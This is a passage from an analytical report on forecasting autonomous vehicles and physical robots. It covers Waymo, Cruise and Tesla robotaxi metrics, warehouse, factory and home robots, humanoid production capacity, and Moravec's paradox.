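| June 2022 | Cruise, a General Motors company, gets California's first permit to deploy driverless taxis |
| August 2023 | Waymo gets the same permission |
| Late 2023 | Cruise stops its service |
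| February 2026 | Waymo reaches its tenth metropolitan area |
| September 2026 | Waymo reaches 14 cities |

The races gave a good indication of who would matter in the field, since Google hired several people from the winning university teams, including Chris Urmson, but they were a poor guide to timing. Six vehicles handled traffic in a mock town in 2007, and it took another thirteen years for a company to offer the public driverless rides in one quiet suburb, Chandler. Google's own first target was also a poor guide to timing. Its engineers set out to drive ten 100-mile routes without a person stepping in, and finished in 2010, a decade before the Chandler service opened.

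The count of 14 comes from Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026). Quartz (2026) listed the other eleven in July: Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston, Los Angeles, Miami, Nashville, Orlando, Phoenix, San Antonio and San Francisco.

Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, 50% more than a year earlier. The data come from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services in the state (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

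At the end of 2025, Waymo (2025) said it was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. California accounted for about 56% of its driverless miles in the second quarter. If California had the same share of rides in September, Waymo was giving about 640,000 rides a week nationwide, perhaps somewhat more because the newer cities were growing. At that rate, it would need to grow by more than half in the last three months of the year to reach its goal.

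### Disengagement reports

For years, people ranked self-driving companies using California's disengagement reports. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses the cars, required every company testing with a driver on board to report its miles driven and its number of disengagements each year. A disengagement counted if the technology failed or the test driver had to take over for safety. Dividing the miles by the disengagements gives a simple score.

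| Reporting year | Waymo, miles per disengagement | Cruise, miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5,600 | 1,300 |
| 2018 | 11,200 | 5,200 |
| 2019 | 13,200 | 12,200 |
| 2020 | 29,900 | 28,500 |
| 2021 | 8,000 | 41,700 |
| 2022 | 17,100 | 95,900 |

Companies could improve their disengagement scores without improving their cars. They decided for themselves which takeovers had been necessary for safety, and Google replayed takeovers in a simulator to judge what the car would have done. They could also test on easy roads, or do their difficult testing in another state, where it didn't count. In early 2020 Cruise's co-founder Kyle Vogt called it a myth that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial service, and Waymo complained that the metric could not distinguish its cars from its rivals'. Both companies had an interest in saying so, but they also ranked near the top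 on that metric at the time.

Miles per disengagement is a nearly meaningless measure when a company has driven few miles. AutoX, a Chinese-founded company, reported one disengagement in about 50,000 miles in 2021, which put it ahead of both Cruise and Waymo. With only one event, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 9,000 miles to one per 2 million. Baidu ranked ahead of Waymo in 2019 based on only six disengagements.

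CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* lists thirteen companies that have filed reports in its pilot programme for passenger services since 2018. Only Waymo and Cruise had filed reports as deployed services by mid-2026. Zoox, which Amazon owns, filed the first pilot report and was still in the pilot more than seven years later. AutoX, now called Tensor, has been in the pilot since 2019.

The score picked out the right two companies in 2020, but it also ranked AutoX third that year. It was worse at predicting dates. A forecaster who extended Waymo's trend in early 2021 would have expected another good year. Instead the score fell by almost three-quarters as Waymo moved much more of its testing into San Francisco, where driving is harder. A few months later, in March 2022, Waymo's cars were driving employees around the city with nobody at the wheel.

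Very large differences in disengagement rates were still informative. Apple reported a disengagement about every mile in 2018, and it closed its car project in 2024 without selling a car.

### Test miles

The total distance each company drove was a better guide to who would deploy. Waymo and Cruise drove the most test miles in California every year from 2017 to 2022, usually by a wide margin, and they are the two companies that went on to deploy. Each test mile requires a car and a trained driver paid by the hour, so this measure is expensive to game. It probably worked because it reflected which owners were willing to keep paying. A company close to launching also has more reason to test.

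Miles driven did not predict when paid driverless service would start. Waymo drove over a million test miles in California in 2018 but couldn't charge for a driverless ride there until August 2023. Its total mileage also grew unevenly. It took ten years to drive its first 10 million miles on public roads and one more year to drive the next 10 million, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*.

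### How many miles would prove a car safe

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Their simplest case uses the same arithmetic as the example of a robot that makes 300 attempts without a failure. If people die in crashes at a rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is e^(−rn). For 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%, so n must be at least about 3 ÷ r. The American rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

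Showing that the cars are slightly safer than people takes far more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a company would need about 11 billion miles to detect a 20% improvement in the death rate, which would take the same hundred cars 500 years. They concluded that developers could not prove safety before launch through test driving alone and would need other methods.

As predicted, Waymo had not driven enough to pass the test when it opened its Chandler service. It had about 20 million test miles, roughly a fourteenth of the 275 million miles without a death that the easiest version requires. It reached 275 million driverless miles only around July 2026, when it was already in more than ten cities, and it still hasn't passed the test because people have died in crashes involving its cars. In one of them, in San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car ran into stopped traffic that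 included an empty Waymo. At Waymo's average of 3.9 million miles a week in the second quarter of 2026, driving the 11 billion miles that a harder version requires would take more than fifty years.

Using these figures as a forecast, and expecting no driverless service until a company had driven 275 million miles, would have put the start of service about six years too late. Companies and regulators accepted less than statistical proof, as they do with most new products.

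### Crash rates against human drivers

Kalra and Paddock's large mileage requirements apply to deaths, which are rare, and to small improvements. Injuries are much more common, and detecting a large difference takes far fewer miles. Waymo publishes a comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. By the end of June 2026, the comparison covered 271.3 million driverless miles. The counts below are calculated from Waymo's published percentages.

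| Crashes in which | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone was seriously injured or killed | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag went off in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Anyone was injured | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault. The improvement is smallest for rear-end crashes, which make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes (88, against an expected 169). For deaths alone, Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to draw a conclusion. At RAND's rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance, so even zero deaths would only just count as evidence.

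These figures may overstate Waymo's safety advantage. The human drivers in the comparison include drunk and tired ones. The comparison covers surface streets but not freeways, and it can't adjust for the time of day. About half of Waymo's miles are driven with no passenger to injure, although that doesn't affect the airbag count, which shows a similar reduction. In February, Fortune (2026) quoted a piece by David Zipper, a transport researcher at MIT, who argued that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver. That may be true for a single trip on a particular route, but a difference this large is hard to dismiss for the average mile on the streets where Waymo operates.

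Crash counts also miss other kinds of harm. The Verge reported that a driverless Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. Events like this would rarely appear in the federal crash data. By July the federal road safety agency had warned about robotaxis getting in the way of emergency crews, according to CBT News' *Waymo launching driverless rides in four new cities*.

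The crash record is of limited use for predicting when a driverless service will start, because a company has to deploy before it can drive the millions of miles needed to build one. Waymo reached its first million driverless miles in early 2023, more than two years after its Chandler service opened, and Waymo (2023) reported two collisions in that distance serious enough for a police report. The record has been more useful for judging whether a service would spread. Waymo's rate of serious crashes was about a tenth of the human rate after 127 million miles and had not worsened after 271 million, even as the company kept adding cars. A forecaster could reasonably have taken the 127-million-mile figure as a sign that safety alone wouldn't stop the expansion.

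### Remote staff on a normal day and in a power cut

Brooks expects the human intervention rate to decide whether robotaxis make money, and the CPUC data now include one measure of it. Hubbard reports that remote staff helped stopped Waymos in California 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, about four times per 100 rides or once every 206 miles. This counts only stopped cars, and a car can also send a question while moving, so it doesn't settle the dispute over how often the cars need advice. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so remote help was growing in proportion to miles driven.

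An average of this kind does not show the worst case, as the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025 demonstrated. Waymo (2026) described the sequence in a filing to the CPUC. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent for confirmation and wait for the reply, which usually comes quickly. The first lights failed at about noon, and the cars coped for several hours. At around 5 p.m. requests rose well above the usual rate and replies slowed down. Some cars sat waiting at junctions where traffic was already disorderly. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m.

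Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a stoppage. Some were unrelated to dark traffic lights. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff had to collect the other cars. Emergency workers moved two cars by hand. Waymo at first kept these numbers confidential and declined to give them at a hearing on 9 January, but published them three weeks later.

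If each of 829 cars sends one request an hour and an agent takes 30 seconds to answer, seven agents can keep up. If a power cut then makes each car ask for help at a dark junction every two minutes, the same fleet needs more than 200 agents. The cars haven't become worse at driving, but they all need help at once. Calculations that multiply success rates, or convert them into hours between failures, usually treat failures as independent, but cars running the same software in the same city often fail together.

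Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to tell the cars that an area has lost power, so they send fewer requests. That should prevent a repeat of this event. A forecaster should still expect other unforeseen problems, since nobody had listed a power cut among the main obstacles to robotaxis beforehand.

### The freeway pause and the empty miles

Waymo stopped using freeways in May 2026 and didn't return to them until the end of July. Rides in California fell from a weekly peak of 330,400 in April to about 315,000 in June and 288,000 in July and August, before jumping to 357,000 in September. Hubbard notes that the dip matches the pause, though the data can't prove the cause. A forecast that extended the growth of 2025 through the summer would have been much too high.

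Distance also stopped being a good measure of service. Waymo drove 18% more miles in California in the third quarter than in the second, but gave 3% fewer rides. The share of miles with no rider on board rose from 41.1% to 47.9%. In the third quarter the fleet drove about 8.2 miles per ride, 4.25 of them with a rider on board. *Only 54% of miles traveled by Waymos in California have a passenger*, a study of the same regulator's data, found that a large share of miles had been driven without a rider since the service began.

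Hubbard suggests several causes, including a fleet that grew ahead of demand and cars getting ready for new areas. Both are plausible for a company expanding quickly, and both would be temporary. But empty miles cost money, and cars need remote help as often on them as on miles with passengers. A forecast of driverless miles could come true even if the number of passengers did not grow.

### Cruise

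Cruise was ahead of Waymo in San Francisco by the measures available at the time. The CPUC gave Cruise the state's first permit for driverless passenger trials in June 2021 and the first driverless deployment permit a year later. In January 2023, Cruise could charge for rides with nobody at the wheel and Waymo could not, The Verge reported. Cruise's test cars drove more than five times as far per disengagement as Waymo's in 2022.

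On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise was not open with regulators about the dragging, and California suspended the company's driverless permits that month. Cruise then stopped its service everywhere, and General Motors closed the robotaxi business in December 2024.

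Anyone who predicted in 2021 that Cruise would run a paid driverless service by 2023 was right, but Cruise no longer existed a year and a half after that deadline. None of the public measures would have warned them. Disengagement counts covered driving with a trained driver ready to take over, and nobody had measured what a car does with a person underneath it. The measures also couldn't show how the company would behave after an accident, and that behavior did as much damage as the accident itself. A forecast of a lasting service has to include some chance that the operator loses its permit or its owner's support. One of the two companies deployed in California is gone, so that chance is clearly not small, but two companies are far too few to estimate it.

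### Tesla

Elon Musk has long argued that Tesla's advantage lies in its customers' cars. When Tesla gave its first rides without a monitor in January 2026, customers had driven 7.4 billion miles with its Full Self-Driving software, according to The Verge. They were supposed to watch the road on all of those miles, which add up to about 370 times the distance Waymo had driven in testing before it opened in Chandler.

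Tesla's Austin robotaxis were slow to become driverless. In March 2026, nine months after the launch, Tesla was running only one unsupervised car at a time, in a small part of the city, Electrek reported. Some months later, a crowd-sourced tracker could find only 14 unsupervised cars. Safety monitors seem to have gone from the whole Austin fleet in August, although the tracker improved its counting at the same time, according to The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows*.

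Disengagement rates had suggested the delay. Around the time of the launch, Tesla owners who recorded their own drives were reporting a critical disengagement about every 340 miles, according to Fortune (2025). Waymo had reported a disengagement every 30,000 miles in the year it opened in Chandler. The true gap was probably smaller than ninetyfold, because the two counts use different definitions and Tesla's owners drive everywhere, but it was still wide enough to show that Tesla wasn't about to remove its monitors across whole cities.

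Tesla's early crash record pointed the same way. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles by February 2026, when nearly all the cars still had a monitor, and compared this with human drivers, who have one minor collision every 229,000 miles by Tesla's figures. This is unfair to Tesla because robotaxi companies have to report small bumps that people don't. Waymo's count in California, which includes any contact however slight, is a better comparison. It was 6 per million miles in the third quarter of 2026, against about 17 for Tesla's early fleet. The reporting rules aren't identical, so this is only a rough sign that Tesla's crash rate was two or three times as high.

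Once the monitors left, the service grew fast.

| 2026 | Tesla's driverless service |
|---|---|
| January | First rides without a monitor |
| Late July | 380,000 unsupervised miles in total |
| 3 September | More than 1 million miles in total |
| Mid-October | 558,000 miles in its best week |
| 2 December | 10 million "autonomous" miles in total, and about 1,300 vehicles |

Tesla didn't say whether the last figure includes supervised miles. To drive 9 million unsupervised miles between early September and early December, it would have needed to average about 690,000 a week, more than it drove in its best week up to mid-October. It could have done so if growth continued, but that is not established.

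Musk said in October that the race with Waymo "was never a real contest." Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, explains that the chart he was responding to compared Tesla's latest week in Austin, 438,000 miles, with Waymo's weekly average there from April to June, 406,000. Nationally, Waymo was driving about seven times as far each week. Still, Tesla went from a single car to half a million miles a week in about seven months, while Waymo took more than two years after opening in Chandler to drive its first million miles. Tesla's supervised miles did not help predict when it would start. They may have helped it grow after that, though Tesla was also following a path Waymo had already cleared with regulators and the public.

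### From the first ride to the tenth city

Google gave its first driverless ride on a public road in October 2015. The first service open to everyone came five years later, or three years after regular testing began in Chandler in 2017. Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) announced the company's tenth metropolitan area in February 2026, five years and four months after that service opened. A prediction made after the 2015 ride that ten cities would have service by 2020 would have been about six years early.

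The same steps now take much less time in each new place.

| Place | Driverless testing starts | First public riders | Open to everyone | Months from first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chandler | November 2017 | 2019 | October 2020 | 35 |
| San Francisco | March 2022 | 2023 | June 2024 | 27 |
| Dallas | Late 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 | About 8 |
| San Diego and Tampa | July 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 | About 3 |

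In November 2025 Waymo announced driverless operation in five new cities, starting with Miami, and called the step "routine," according to Tesla North's *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service to 5 Major U.S. Cities* (2025). For Waymo it largely was, but the pace in each city doesn't depend only on the cars. Las Vegas was on the same list as San Diego and Tampa in July, but it was not among the cities that opened to riders in September. In California, Waymo asked the CPUC in January 2026 for permission to expand its service and use a new vehicle, and the CPUC approved the request in August, more than six months later (CPUC, 2026). San Diego's service opened to everyone two months after the approval.

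## Robots at work in warehouses, laundries and homes

Regulators require Waymo to report its rides, crashes and remote help, but no regulator requires warehouses to report how often their robots drop things. For robots that handle objects, forecasters have to rely on company announcements, customers' remarks and occasional trials. The February 2026 survey by Rivière and Denain, which rated robots on fourteen tasks, is still the most careful attempt to sort this evidence.

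They chose commercially valuable tasks that need skills used in other jobs and had enough demonstrations or deployments to judge. They assessed each task for reliability, speed, cost and transfer, then placed it on the deployment ladder. Much of the evidence came from the robot makers' own videos.

| Stage in February 2026 | Industry | Home | Moving about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early research | Assemble flat-pack furniture | Cook simple meals | None |
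| Significant limits in lab | Connect cables inside a PC; insert small objects such as keys | Water plants; clean a kitchen; take out the rubbish | None |
| Validated in lab | Sort packages on a conveyor belt | Fold basic laundry; tidy a bedroom | None |
| Pilot | None | None | Carry a person through a building; deliver food |
| Production | Pick items of varying weight and fragility | None | Survey underwater |

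All three tasks that consist mainly of moving about had left the laboratory, but only one of the eleven that involve handling things had.

The ratings are for whole tasks, and robots already do narrower versions of some of them commercially. The battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs and claims 99% reliability at human speed. These connectors hang on flexible cables, which are hard for robots to handle because they twist and sag. The survey's cable task was harder because a robot would have to work inside a cramped computer case. No one had tried this with a robot.

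### Warehouse picking and commercial laundry

Amazon's Vulcan is a fixed arm that takes items out of storage pods and stows them in compartments. It handles both books and bags of sweets at close to human speed. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers onto a conveyor belt and appears to be faster than a person. The roboticists who estimated that such work is more than 99% reliable thought the figure might be as high as 99.9%.

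Both robots get human help that a success rate may not capture. Vulcan calls a person when it can't handle an item, and an employee has to bring Stretch to each container. If Amazon doesn't count the items Vulcan hands over, Vulcan's success rate will look better than one from a laboratory that counts every attempt. Handing over items still suits a warehouse, because a person can deal with an occasional item while the robot continues with the rest.

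DYNA Robotics has the best evidence of long runs with soft objects. In a 24-hour test, its robot folded more than 850 napkins at about 60% of human speed, with no human help and a 99.4% success rate, or about five failures. In a deployment at Monster Laundry, DYNA folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% were accepted. One robot working day and night at the napkin pace would have folded about 77,000 items in that time, so DYNA must have used several robots or folded towels much faster. The acceptance rate doesn't measure how often people had to help, since a towel could pass inspection even if an employee had to untangle it for the robot first.

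Clothes are harder for robots to fold than towels. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans. Its robot took about five times as long as a person to fold simple items, and about twenty times as long to fold an inside-out T-shirt. But its π0.6 policy folded 50 items it had never seen, in a home it had never worked in. DYNA has also shown its robots folding in new places, including a car park, though its commercial work is limited to towels and napkins.

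### Package sorting since February

Package sorting has the strongest case for a higher rating since the survey. Rivière and Denain based their rating on a one-hour uncut video in which a humanoid from the company Figure handled packages with a claimed 95% accuracy, about four times slower than an average worker. In May 2026 Figure livestreamed three of its newer Figure 03 robots sorting packages in what it had planned as an eight-hour test. Noqta's *Figure AI's F.03 Humanoids Cross 200 Hours of Nonstop Package Sorting* (2026) gives the total as roughly 249,560 packages in 200 hours, or about one every three seconds for the three robots together.

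The robots ran without hardware failures, remote control or emergency interventions, according to Live in the Future. Those counts don't include misplaced packages, of which there would have been about 2,500 at a 99% success rate. The roboticist Ayanna Howard noticed packages going onto the belt with the barcode facing the wrong way, and one that a robot knocked off. According to Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*, she also pointed out that the robots were doing only a small part of the job.

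The run is strong evidence that the machines can last, but it was Figure's own demonstration, so the task still fits "validated in lab" better than "pilot".

Progress is less apparent in the home. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, April 2026) reports Stanford's finding that robots fail about 88% of household tasks. Robot food delivery still appears to be at the pilot stage, since the robots depend on people at both ends of the trip.

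Warehouse robots are starting to use larger models. Amazon runs a 62-billion-parameter model on 500 robots, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. That is at most one in 2,000 of its robots.

### Humanoids in factories

Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* is one of the fullest accounts of a humanoid at work. The older Figure 02 loaded sheet metal at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. In each cycle it placed three parts on a fixture, to within five millimetres, and conventional robots then welded them. Over eleven months it ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts.

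Figure set targets of more than 99% of cycles correct in each shift, no human interventions, and 84 seconds per cycle, but did not publish the rates the robot achieved. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts would take 30,000 cycles, or about 700 hours at the target pace. The robot therefore either worked more slowly than planned or spent over 500 hours waiting, perhaps because the line had stopped. Its forearm failed more often than any other component, and Figure redesigned the wrist electronics for the next model.

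BMW's Benedikt Torka called this a successful deployment, and the plant took Figure 03 in 2026. Figure's robots stopped loading sheet metal when the company retired the older model. The new robot picks parts in the order the assembly line needs them and pulls a heavy cart. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026) calls this a "first demonstration", and Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg* describes it as a test.

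Digit, a humanoid from Agility Robotics, has a longer commercial record. It moves plastic crates called totes in a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO, and had moved 100,000 by November 2025, according to Robotics & Automation News (2025). Even if Digit had moved all of them in 2025, the site would have averaged only about 300 a day. According to *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), a tally by the investment firm Nexithon Technologies, Agility reports about 98% accuracy "while on-task" and more than 65,000 operating hours across all its customers, but nobody publishes totes per robot per hour, uptime or the share of tasks that need a person.

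Agility's finances suggest that the work is still small in scale. The company had $1.8 million in net sales and an operating loss of $140 million in 2025 (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $174,362. Agility plans to rent out its next model for about $8,500 a month, so that revenue would cover six months' rent on three to four robots.

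GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, said the company had not yet made a return on its humanoids and expected one in a couple of years. The top rung of the ladder requires proven economic value, so Digit belongs on the pilot rung. But GXO will add Digits at two more warehouses from early 2027, and a repeat order from a customer that has watched the robots for two years is much better evidence than a video.

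Chinese companies ship most of the world's humanoids, and figures are available for a few of their factory trials. Nexithon Technologies describes an eight-hour trial in which a robot called the G2 completed 2,283 tasks without an error and cut the time for a seat-belt component from 18 seconds to 12.9. This result gives 95% confidence that the success rate is at least 99.87%, but only for that job in that factory. Sewing robots from another company, Aitu, separate pieces of fabric with 97% success.

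The Chinese maker AGIBOT has proposed a better measure than the number of robots shipped. It calls the measure Worken, and O’Shei (2026), in *Measuring robot fleets by autonomous hours over shipments*, gives the formula:

Worken = active robots × autonomous hours × output compared with a person's

If a company has shipped 1,000 robots but only 100 work, each for six hours a day at half a person's speed, the fleet does 300 hours' worth of human work a day. O'Shei thinks most deployments fall short on autonomous hours, because powered-on time often includes operator interventions, resets and pauses for overheated motors. Alex Zhou, who founded the robot company LinkerBot, estimates that buyers installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025 and that only a few thousand were working.

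### What NEO does by itself

1X's NEO, which is 168 centimetres tall and weighs 30 kilograms, is the household humanoid closest to ordinary buyers. 1X sells it for $20,000 with priority delivery in 2026, and says the $499-a-month version will ship later. The company's new factory in Hayward, California, is in full production. The first robots off the line were due to go to 1X's laboratory and home tests, according to the announcement on ohsem.me. 1X planned to deliver NEO to private customers by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. That deadline is less than four weeks away.

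The article *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, lists what NEO can do out of the box. It can find its way around a flat, open doors, fetch objects, switch on lights, hold a conversation and go to a socket when its four-hour battery runs low. It needs further training to do laundry, cleaning and kitchen work. When NEO can't do a chore, the owner can book an "Expert Mode" session in an app. At the agreed time, a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset operates the robot remotely to do the chore, and 1X uses the recording to train the robot's policy.

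Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal spent a day with NEO. It put forks in a dishwasher, wiped a table, folded a sweater and fetched water, but an operator controlled it the whole time. In a test for the New York Times podcast Hard Fork, NEO couldn't pick an object up off the floor, and a person had to finish its tasks. Bernt Børnich, who runs 1X, says that operators will do much of the work at first and that early buyers must accept that 1X staff will see their homes.

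By mid-2026 1X still hadn't specified which functions would be fully autonomous, according to OODA Loop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026*. Sales of NEO will therefore show that people will pay for a humanoid at home, but not that it can do housework alone. They will also give 1X a reason to rely less on remote operators. If an operator costs $20 an hour, 25 hours of remote work a month would use up the whole subscription fee.

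### What separated the working robots from the rest

The cases differ in several ways that might explain why some robots have jobs and others don't.

| Robot and job | Success rate | Speed compared with a person | Surroundings | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulcan and Stretch, picking and unloading | Over 99% | About equal or faster | Warehouse | Production |
| CATL's humanoids, battery connectors | 99%, claimed | Equal | Factory line | In use |
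| DYNA, towels and napkins | 99% | 60% | Commercial clients | Paid work |
| Digit, totes | 98% | Not published | Warehouse | Paid, no return yet |
| Loki Robotics, cleaning | Not published | About a tenth, taking out rubbish | Campuses and offices | In use, with remote control for many unusual cases |
| Physical Intelligence, clothes | 75–95% | A fifth or less | Homes | Laboratory |
| Research robot, computer plugs | 100% | 27 seconds per plug | Laboratory | Laboratory |

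In most of these cases, success rate separates the robots that have paid work from those that don't. The robots with paid handling work and a published rate succeed at least 98% of the time, while Physical Intelligence's robot does worse on clothes. The computer-plug robot is an exception, because it succeeded every time but stayed in the laboratory. It was slow, and it handled stiff plugs in easy reach, a task conventional machines can already do. Most of the high rates also come from robots already at work, so they aren't evidence that a good laboratory score came first. A rate of about 98% seems to be required for paid handling work, but reaching it doesn't predict that a robot will get such work.

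Speed is a poor guide to whether a robot is ready for regular work. Loki Robotics' machines ran eight-hour shifts for over six months, although one took about ten times as long as a person to take out rubbish. A Chinese company's humanoid watered plants in less than twice the time a person needs, but it sometimes poured water on the leaves and is not in regular use. Speed matters most where other machines or people are waiting for the robot, as on BMW's line. Elsewhere, longer hours can make up for slowness. A robot rented at $8,500 a month costs about $48 an hour if it works eight hours a day for 22 days, and about $14 an hour if it works 20 hours every day.

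A February ranking of these robots by the transfer they had shown would have put Physical Intelligence near the top, ahead of several companies with paying customers. But some jobs require little transfer. Vulcan handles thousands of different items, but always in the same kind of workspace. Rivière and Denain are probably right that transfer is the main obstacle to wider use. Forecasters should use it to judge how far robots will spread beyond warehouses and factories, not which ones will get work there first.

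The clearest difference between the cases is how much control the customer has over the surroundings. Commercial robots that pick, fold and carry mostly work where the customer can arrange the objects, keep the layout the same and send a person when something goes wrong. This fits the RoboColosseum results, in which policies did far better after training on site than in unfamiliar places. Control also helps explain the high success rates, so a handful of cases can't separate the two explanations.

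Robots can work commercially in places nobody controls, as underwater survey vehicles do in the open sea, though these don't have to handle anything. A controlled workplace also doesn't guarantee a profit. GXO controls its warehouse and still hasn't made money from Digit. Even if a factory fixed every detail of a job such as putting earphones in their case, a purpose-built machine would do it better than a general robot trained on that one task. Before forecasting a deployment, it therefore helps to ask what the customer would otherwise use.

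### How many robots factories could build

Once robots are useful, the number in use depends on how fast factories can make them. Denain and Rivière estimated production in 2025 and its recent growth.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
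| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuums | 33 million | 3.5 years |

They distrust the figure for humanoids because the starting numbers were tiny and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Output has still stayed fairly close to that trend. Doubling every six months would mean about 64,000 humanoids in 2026, and the research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 shipped by the end of September, 16,000 of them in the third quarter, according to HumanoidMegaHub. Bank of America's forecast of 90,000 now looks too high, since makers would have to ship about 52,000 in the last quarter. Theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the recent growth, so shipments are a poor measure of how much useful work the robots do.

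The part most likely to limit humanoid production is the high-precision reducer, a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, and typically six of them are planetary reducers. Existing suppliers make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, enough for about 500,000 humanoids if humanoid makers bought them all. That is about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025.

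That limit is far above current orders. Agility plans to deploy about 7,000 of its next-generation Digit robots by 2030, and had built about ten by November. For now, deployment is limited by a shortage of jobs that humanoids can do profitably.

Denain and Rivière estimated how many humanoids makers could produce if the robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. They looked at how quickly industries had grown after sudden demand, such as fighter plane production in the Second World War and drone production in Ukraine. They also considered the time needed to build factories, which is six to nine months in China at best and usually two years or more in the West. They concluded that by the end of 2030 makers could clearly be producing 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Producing 10 million a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's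 in Texas.

Even the top of that range is too low for the most ambitious household forecast, which puts humanoids in 10% of American homes by 2030. To meet it, American homes alone would need about 13 million robots. If output grew by the same percentage each year, from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 to 10 million a year at the end of 2030, factories would build about 7.5 million humanoids in those three years.

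Better hands would worsen the shortage of small reducers. Tesla's Optimus has about 50 motorised joints in each hand, and if other makers follow, each robot could need three or more times as many reducers. Makers may be able to avoid some of this increase, since Physical Intelligence has done precise work with simple grippers. Warehouse and light factory jobs also mostly don't need full hand dexterity, so production of robots for those jobs could grow first even if small reducers remain scarce.

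## Why forecasts about the physical world came out too early

Factories can already build more humanoids than customers have profitable work for, so a shortage of robots can't explain why car makers and governments mostly gave dates that were too early. Roboticists and their critics have proposed several other explanations, but a good one has to account for both the missed dates and the cases where forecasters expected too little, such as the robot half-marathon and Waymo's service in San Francisco.

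### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. He attributed this contrast, known as Moravec's paradox, to evolution, which had refined sensing and movement for about a billion years but abstract thought for perhaps less than 100,000. People don't notice how much work their brains do to pick up a cup, so a forecaster who judges a chore by how hard it feels will expect robots to do it too soon.

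The machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016 seem to have made this mistake when they expected machines to replace surgeons before proving publishable theorems. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) points out that by 2025, language models could solve olympiad mathematics problems at gold-medal standard but couldn't write down the answer with a pencil. The paradox was nearly thirty years old when the researchers took the survey, so knowing about it evidently doesn't prevent the mistake.

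The essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that nobody has ever tested the claim. Plenty of tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as measuring an image's brightness, and plenty are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Researchers find neither kind interesting, so they remember only the tasks that fit the paradox. Recognising objects in pictures was a standard example until deep learning largely solved it around 2012. The main ideas behind deep learning already existed when Moravec published his book. A forecaster who relied on the paradox in 2011 would have missed the breakthrough, and the essay calls it "false comfort" to assume that robotics can't have one too.

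Robots have outrun the human half-marathon record but still struggle to pick things up. This is a different problem for Moravec's argument, which implies that running should be the harder skill for a machine because legs have been evolving for much longer than hands.

In Physical Intelligence's better version of the idea, a skill is hard for a machine when nobody has recorded it in a form the machine can learn from. Nobody posts instructions for moving your arm while you scrub a greasy pan, because everyone knows how to do it and nobody can put it into words. A model trained on web text therefore learns a lot of mathematics but very little about scrubbing.

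### The 100,000-year data gap

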